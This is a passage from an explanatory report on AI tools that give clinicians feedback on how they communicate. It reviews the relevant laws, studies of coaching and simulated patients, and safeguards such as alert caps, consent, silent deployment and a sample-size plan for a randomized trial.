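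The recording also contains the physician's voice. The Commission expects organisations that use emotion analysis software on other people to take precautions against screening their employees. A scribe that attributed some of the physician's sentences to the patient could infer her emotions by mistake. Hungary's data protection authority acted on emotion analysis at work before the AI Act existed, ordering Budapest Bank in 2022 to stop analyzing emotions in recorded voices.

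### Therapists in Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and other licensed therapists but excludes physicians. It prohibits therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". The ban is not limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover a distress label inferred from a transcript as well as from the voice.

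The law is more permissive about treatment. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, but it may draft recommendations and treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them. The law does not say whether a suggested diagnosis counts as a recommendation. A therapist could probably receive a draft plan for treating depression from software that is not allowed to tell her the client sounds sad. Separation would do nearly the opposite, allowing comments on the conversation but not advice on treatment.

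Talk-time feedback probably qualifies as what the law calls supplementary support, which also includes preparing therapy notes. If the software records or transcribes a session, the therapist must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose, and the client must consent. Consent for note-taking may therefore not cover coaching. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

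The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supports the law. The branch's director of legislative affairs called it "a win for both public protection and professional integrity" in a press release from the state's licensing regulator (IDFPR, 2025). The law has odd effects in a clinic that employs both social workers and physicians. If the man with the burning chest saw a clinical social worker there about his brother's death, she could not use software that labelled him distressed, but his physician could.

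## Safeguards and how to test them

A clinic that complies with these laws still has to decide when clinicians see the feedback, how often it interrupts them, who else can read their scores, and how to detect harm. Researchers and accreditation bodies have proposed safeguards for each of these decisions. Most of the evidence concerns whether clinicians accept a safeguard or learn from it, and hardly any concerns its effect on diagnosis.

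### Moving feedback to after the visit

After-visit feedback avoids the distraction of live alerts, and most clinicians who saw mock-ups of both preferred it.

*Artificial intelligence-generated feedback on social signals in patient-provider communication* describes one of the most complete attempts to build such feedback for clinics. Researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, trained models on 145 recorded primary care visits and designed the feedback with 24 clinicians. They then recorded 108 new visits with 15 clinicians in four clinics.

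The models did poorly on the new visits. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model is right about each of the two ratings, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, for the clinician's dominance, scored 57.7%, and the model for the clinician's warmth scored 44.8%, worse than guessing. The training recordings dated from 2002 to 2006, which may explain part of the drop. All the models passed a fairness test that compared how often they gave each rating to white patients and to others, but a model that guesses would usually pass too.

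The researchers recorded at least seven visits with each clinician, then reviewed a personal report with them in an hour-long video interview. Fourteen of the 15 clinicians gave exit interviews. The sample report includes graphs of hurry and irritation, which the models could not predict, so presumably human coders produced at least some of the ratings. The clinicians' reactions are therefore weak evidence of how they would react to scores from the software. The report also listed dominance as an undesirable behaviour, so a physician who spent five minutes explaining a treatment could score badly for it.

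Most of the clinicians were interested in the reports because they rarely got feedback after residency. Some asked for clips from the recordings to remind them what had been happening when a line on the graph moved. The study ended with these interviews. The researchers did not record later visits or measure diagnoses, so we don't know whether the reports changed how clinicians talked or diagnosed.

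The main burden on clinicians is time. In the design sessions, 20 of the 24 participants worried about finding time to use the feedback properly, especially without pay or training credit. One clinician in the later study expected to look at it once or twice a month. If each report took two minutes to read, a physician with 20 visits a day would need 40 minutes daily, more than four times the nine minutes estimated for live alerts.

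A monthly summary would take less time and would probably be more reliable because it covers many visits. But it would not help the man with the burning chest. The physician might learn that she tends to pass over remarks about grief only weeks after he mentioned his brother.

### Coaching on the same day

A person can give feedback sooner and explain it better than a dashboard can. *Acceptability and feasibility of video-based coaching to enhance clinicians' communication skills* describes a programme in two Houston primary care clinics between October 2018 and October 2019. A coach in a nearby room watched each visit on live video and marked moments worth discussing. The coach then made short video clips and met the clinician the same day for about 15 minutes to discuss no more than two tips and practise them in role-play.

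The coaches had public health degrees and no clinical training. Following a script, they told clinicians, "You're the medical expert. I'm just the communication coach." This protected the clinicians' self-esteem and kept the coaches out of diagnosis. The coaches took three to four months to learn to do this.

Most of the clinicians the team approached (76%) took part, and those who declined usually said they lacked time. The 23 participants, 15 of them residents, rated the feedback and the coaches between 6.4 and 6.8 out of 7 on average, and 91% thought the session was the right length. These ratings suggest that clinicians will accept criticism of how they communicate when it comes privately and in small amounts. The team did not test whether the participants communicated better afterwards.

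Coaching a clinician on a 15-minute visit takes the coach about an hour, with 15 minutes spent watching, about 30 making clips and 15 talking. Software could find the clips and leave the conversation to a person, which would save most of that hour, but the Houston team did not try this.

### Whether practice carries over

Practice with simulated patients can't harm real patients, but it helps them only if clinicians later use the skills in real consultations. Several recent studies partly tested whether they do.

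*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of SOPHIE, the University of Rochester's simulated patient with advanced cancer. About half of the 51 participants, who were students and practising clinicians, spent 30 minutes talking with SOPHIE and reading its automated feedback. The rest spent the same time reading about the same skills. Before and after the training, each participant held a video conversation with a human actor. The actor and four other people scored each conversation without knowing which training the participant had received.

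On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group improved by 0.09 more than the reading group, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.14. The gain carried over from software to conversations with actors, though the actors also played cancer patients and the second conversation came soon after the training. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from the practice, because the reading group had neither.

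*AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* (Borg, Schiött and colleagues, 2026) is a Swedish study that isolated the effect of automated feedback. All 115 medical students worked through the same nine simulated rheumatology patients, some of them played by a talking robotic head. After five of the cases, 61 students received about a page of automated comments on how they had taken the history. All the students then interviewed an actor playing a patient with a rheumatic back disease, and a specialist who did not know who had received feedback graded them.

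The students who received feedback scored 7.39 out of 10, compared with 6.68 for the others, and 97% of them passed, compared with 80%. They practiced in English and took the examination in Swedish, so they had learned more than set phrases. The clear gain was in the general medical history. Scores for communication at the start and end of the interview did not differ significantly. Neither did scores for diagnosis and management, which were worth only one point. The researchers assigned students by hospital site and week instead of at random, so other explanations are possible.

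This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether feedback on a conversation improves the history a student takes, and the feedback did improve it. A one-point item could hardly show whether a fuller history then led to better diagnoses.

Live feedback during practice has weaker support. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, 28 physicians in Tübingen each held two typed conversations with simulated patients while the software named the techniques they were using. An expert judged 79% of this feedback completely correct. After the first conversation, the software pointed out the two techniques each physician had used least. The physicians used those techniques an average of 0.21 times in the first conversation and 0.84 times in the second.

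The size of the effect is uncertain because there was no control group. Techniques that someone happened to use least will tend to become more common next time even without feedback. Right after the training, 81% of the physicians agreed that such practice could improve how they talk with patients in everyday work, but only 46% agreed five months later. Seventeen of the 28 physicians diagnosed both simulated patients correctly, but there was no comparison group without live feedback.

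The largest experiment, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), involved 968 American adults rather than clinicians. They comforted three simulated partners in turn by text, and some received personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations. Of the coached participants, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of people without coaching and 9.0% of those who watched short instructional videos. A language model scored the conversations, and independent human raters also tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

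The coach also taught people to give less unsolicited advice. That suits someone comforting a friend, but the man with the burning chest came to the clinic for advice. A hospital that adopted general-purpose empathy coaching could be training its physicians to give less of the advice their patients need.

Smaller projects show how easily confidence can grow more than skill. In *Large language model–based simulated patient training for heart failure palliative care communication*, physicians' ratings of their knowledge rose from 2.3 before practice to 4.0 after, and their ratings of their confidence rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Their ratings of their own conversation skills rose by only 0.3, which was not statistically significant. In *CandorMD*, Lin, Sabour and colleagues (2026) built a system for practising how to tell patients about medical errors and interviewed 12 people about it, but did not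 test whether anyone improved.

None of these studies followed participants into visits with real patients. The California trial, in which actors coached doctors on responding to requests for unnecessary tests, found no change in the tests those doctors ordered for real patients. Practice sessions are therefore a safe place to start. There is reasonable evidence that people learn what the feedback covers, but little evidence yet that patients benefit.

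### Fewer, better and quieter alerts

Clinics that want live alerts can limit them most simply by capping the number per visit. A cap of one would reduce the physician's estimated 108 alerts a day to at most 20, but it wouldn't make the alerts more accurate. If half of all alerts are false, half of the capped ones will be false too, and a false alert in the first minute would block any correct alert later in the visit.

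Higher thresholds improve accuracy, but the software then misses more real lapses. This trade-off suits a clinic better than a classroom, because a physician with a patient waiting has no time to reflect on a mistaken alert. The Tübingen researchers accepted extra false detections in their training tool because these might prompt physicians to reflect.

Software can also withhold feedback when it has too little information. *Large Language Model–Powered 3D Avatars to Train Shared Decision-Making* describes a system instructed to give no feedback when a conversation was too short, and to leave body language out of its feedback. A clinic system could also withhold feedback when it can't tell the voices apart or recognizes the patient's speech badly. But the physician would then get less feedback on visits with patients whose accent or language the software handles poorly, which may be the visits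 where communication most often goes wrong.

Quiet displays interrupt less but are easy to ignore. The evidence for reducing alerts comes from drug alerts and reminders. Nobody seems to have compared communication alerts with and without a cap on their number.

An off switch takes almost no work to build and lets physicians stop live alerts during a difficult conversation, such as one with a patient who is crying. The clinicians who interrupt most may also be the quickest to use it, so a clinic cannot assume that the alerts reach the people who need them. Frequent use of the switch would be an early sign that the alerts are a nuisance, and a clinic can count uses without recording who made them.

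### Who may see the scores

Scores that affect a physician's pay, promotion or reputation give her a reason to raise them in ways that don't help patients. This happened after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards in the early 1990s on death rates after bypass surgery for each hospital or surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, surgeons operated on a healthier mix of patients, spending rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

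The states had adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed, and avoiding patients with those risks improved their scores. Communication scores would be easier to improve in this way. A physician could schedule fewer patients who need an interpreter, give one-word answers or talk at length. She could also recite the words of teach-back without listening to the patient's answer, or decline to record the visits she expects to go badly.

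The analogy is limited because death rates were public and could drive away a surgeon's patients, while a talk-time score would usually stay inside the organization. Rankings may also have helped in Nairobi, where clinicians resolved more red alerts once they could see how they compared with their peers. If visible scores change behaviour, that is a reason to use them, but only when the measure is sound.

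Measures of communication are not yet sound enough to rank individuals. Lin and colleagues cite research by White and colleagues on scoring how doctors disclose errors, in which reliably assessing one doctor took at least 12 raters and nine scenarios. An automated score based on a few visits, from models that do little better than guessing on recordings from new clinics, would mostly reflect luck.

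The clinicians in the Washington and San Diego interviews disagreed about comparing their scores with their colleagues'. One thought friendly competition would motivate people, and another thought it could be "scary" for those sensitive to peer pressure. A clinic could let physicians choose whether to see how they compare with an anonymous group average, and withhold their individual scores from managers. It would need a minimum group size, since each physician in a group of three could infer a good deal about the other two from the average.

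Privacy also has a drawback, because if only the physician can see that she ignores most signs of distress, nobody else can step in. For dangerous behaviour, a hospital still has the complaints, supervision and incident reports it had before the software. Using coaching data for discipline would probably end the coaching, because physicians who can switch off the recorder would do so.

### Consent and recordings

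Consent to an AI scribe may not cover automated coaching on the clinician's communication. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends telling patients how AI may use their data and obtaining consent "where and when relevant". The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and CHAI's members include health systems and technology companies. Asking about coaching separately would let patients accept the scribe and refuse the coaching.

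Asking patients for consent to record takes time, and some refuse. Some clinicians in the 108-visit study expected refusals, and one feared that patients would hold back sensitive matters if recorded. In Houston, all the recorded patients said that the camera had not affected their experience, but patients who would have minded had probably already said no. For the same reason, the feedback would leave out the most guarded patients.

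Stored recordings can leak, be used in court or be used to train a vendor's next product. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to write the permitted uses into their contracts, share only the minimum data, forbid vendors to re-identify patients and reserve the right to audit vendors. They also suggest that contracts cover rights over the software's outputs and any sale of data. In communication feedback, the outputs matter as much as the audio, because a table of interruptions by named physicians is still sensitive after the clinic deletes the recordings.

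Deleting recordings immediately would make disputed alerts harder to check and leave no clips for coaching. The ReflectLive researchers needed the video to show that a disputed gaze warning was correct. Clips were central to the Houston coaching, and clinicians in the 108-visit study asked for them. A reasonable compromise is to keep audio for a few weeks, available only to the physician and to someone checking a disputed alert, and then delete it. No study shows what period is best.

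### Running silently, then in stages

Before clinicians see any alerts, a clinic can run the software during real care with its output hidden from them. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a guide to evaluating health AI, calls this shadow deployment. Reviewers can compare the alerts the software would have sent with the recordings and count how many were false. A guide to the stages of adoption from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, puts silent evaluation before a small pilot.

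Silent running can also show whether the tool performs worse for some patients, if the sample is large enough. If 50% of alerts were false in visits with native English speakers and 60% in visits with other patients, a clinic would need about 385 alerts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 5.4 alerts per visit, that means at least 71 visits per group, and more in practice because alerts from the same visit tend to be right or wrong together.

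Clinicians see no feedback while the system runs silently, so this stage can't show whether feedback distracts them or how else they respond to it. In *Ambient AI* (2026), a testing framework for software that listens to visits, CHAI warns that controls before launch do not reliably predict behaviour in real use and calls for continuous monitoring afterwards. The system would therefore be tried next with a few volunteers, then in one clinic, with each expansion depending on the results of the previous step.

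A stopping rule should state in advance what would halt the rollout. In the earlier example, a third of alerts were false at 95% specificity and half at 90%. A clinic could check 100 alerts a month, each from a different visit, and pause the system if 43 or more were false. If specificity were still 95%, this rule would pause the system by chance in about 3% of monthly checks. If specificity had fallen to 90%, it would do so in about 93%. Listening to three minutes of audio for each alert would take a reviewer five hours a month.

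Regular checks matter because vendors change their products. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical, a maker of medical record software, tests Hyperscribe, which turns recorded visits into record entries. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours reviewing cases and writing scoring criteria for 823 of them, and the company scored each new version on the cases before release. The median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions.

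Almost all of the gain came in one step, when the company moved to newer language models. Its earlier changes to the prompts and data formats had made no visible difference. A later model could just as suddenly make a product worse, so a clinic should repeat its checks whenever the underlying model changes. The share of user comments reporting errors also fell, from 79% in September 2025 to 30% in December. The company evaluated its own product, and the 107 comments came from early adopters.

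The clinicians who wrote the criteria found it hard to capture patients' emotions in them. Communication feedback depends on capturing those emotions, so a similar test bench for it would either take more than 919 hours or measure less.

Clinicians' complaints cannot replace these checks. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed comments that physicians at a large American hospital system sent about their AI scribe. The physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 visits, fewer than 1%. Only 55 of the 470 physicians commented, and one sent 151 comments. Many of the comments described serious faults, including wrong doses and invented diagnoses, and 37 were about mistaken speakers or identities.

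Dai and colleagues stress that a lack of error reports does not mean a tool is safe, because physicians may fix an error without reporting it. Errors in communication feedback would be even less likely to surface, because a physician can see a wrong dose in a note but often can't tell whether she interrupted a patient 12 minutes ago.

When something goes wrong with a tool, the Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to treat it like any other patient safety event and share it confidentially, without names, through an independent organization. They also advise checking tools more often the closer they are to decisions about care. Communication feedback can change the history a physician takes, so hospitals should check it more often than a staff training tool, even though they might classify it as one.

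Accreditation does not settle whether a product is safe. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certificate assesses the hospital's governance and monitoring but does not validate individual tools.

### A trial that would answer the main question

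A randomized trial could show whether live alerts make diagnoses better or worse, which none of these checks can. Clinicians would work with live alerts, the same feedback after visits, or no feedback for some weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off and any alert fatigue to set in. Actors would then visit them unannounced, as they did in Rochester, New York, each playing a patient with a known illness. The main outcome would be whether the clinician diagnosed that illness correctly.

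The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose clinicians without feedback diagnose 80% of the actors correctly, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the five-point difference.

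This assumes that cases are independent, but a clinician who diagnoses one case correctly is more likely to diagnose others correctly. If the correlation between one clinician's cases is 0.05 and each clinician sees ten cases, the required number of cases is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45. The trial then needs about 1,580 cases and 158 clinicians in each group. With more cases per clinician, it would need fewer clinicians but more visits in total.

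| Cases per clinician | Cases per group | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,310 | 262 |
| 10 | 1,580 | 158 |
| 20 | 2,130 | 106 |
| 40 | 3,220 | 80 |

With three groups and ten cases per clinician, the trial would need 474 clinicians and 4,740 actor visits, or almost 1,200 hours of acting at 15 minutes a visit. ReflectLive's evaluation had ten clinicians and 20 visits. Harder cases would require a larger trial. If clinicians got 60% of them right without feedback and 55% with it, each group would need about 222 clinicians.

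Letting each clinician see some patients with alerts and some without would be cheaper. Each clinician would serve as their own comparison, and about 207 clinicians with five cases of each kind could detect the same five-point fall. But a physician who has learned from the alerts to stop interrupting will probably interrupt less when they are off, which would hide part of the effect. Using software to play the patients, as the Spanish study of the diagnostic copilot did, would also save money, though it could not reproduce in-person cues such as a glance at a watch.

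A smaller experiment could test whether an alert momentarily distracts clinicians, using facts planted in an actor's script. Whenever the software detected a communication lapse, it would randomly show or withhold the alert, as the Copenhagen system did, and the actor would mention a planted fact within a few seconds. If clinicians forgot the fact more often after a visible alert, the alert would be the cause, because it was shown at random.

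The main trial should also record how much of the history clinicians obtained, which tests they ordered, how long visits took and how the actors felt. These results would help explain any change in accuracy. If a trial of this size found no difference between two groups, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which would rule out the five-point fall but not one of three points.

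A trial would still miss rare but serious errors. To detect a rise in missed emergencies from 1% to 2% of cases, it would need about 336 clinicians in each group, with ten cases per clinician. Even after a favourable trial, a clinic would need audits and incident reports to find these errors.
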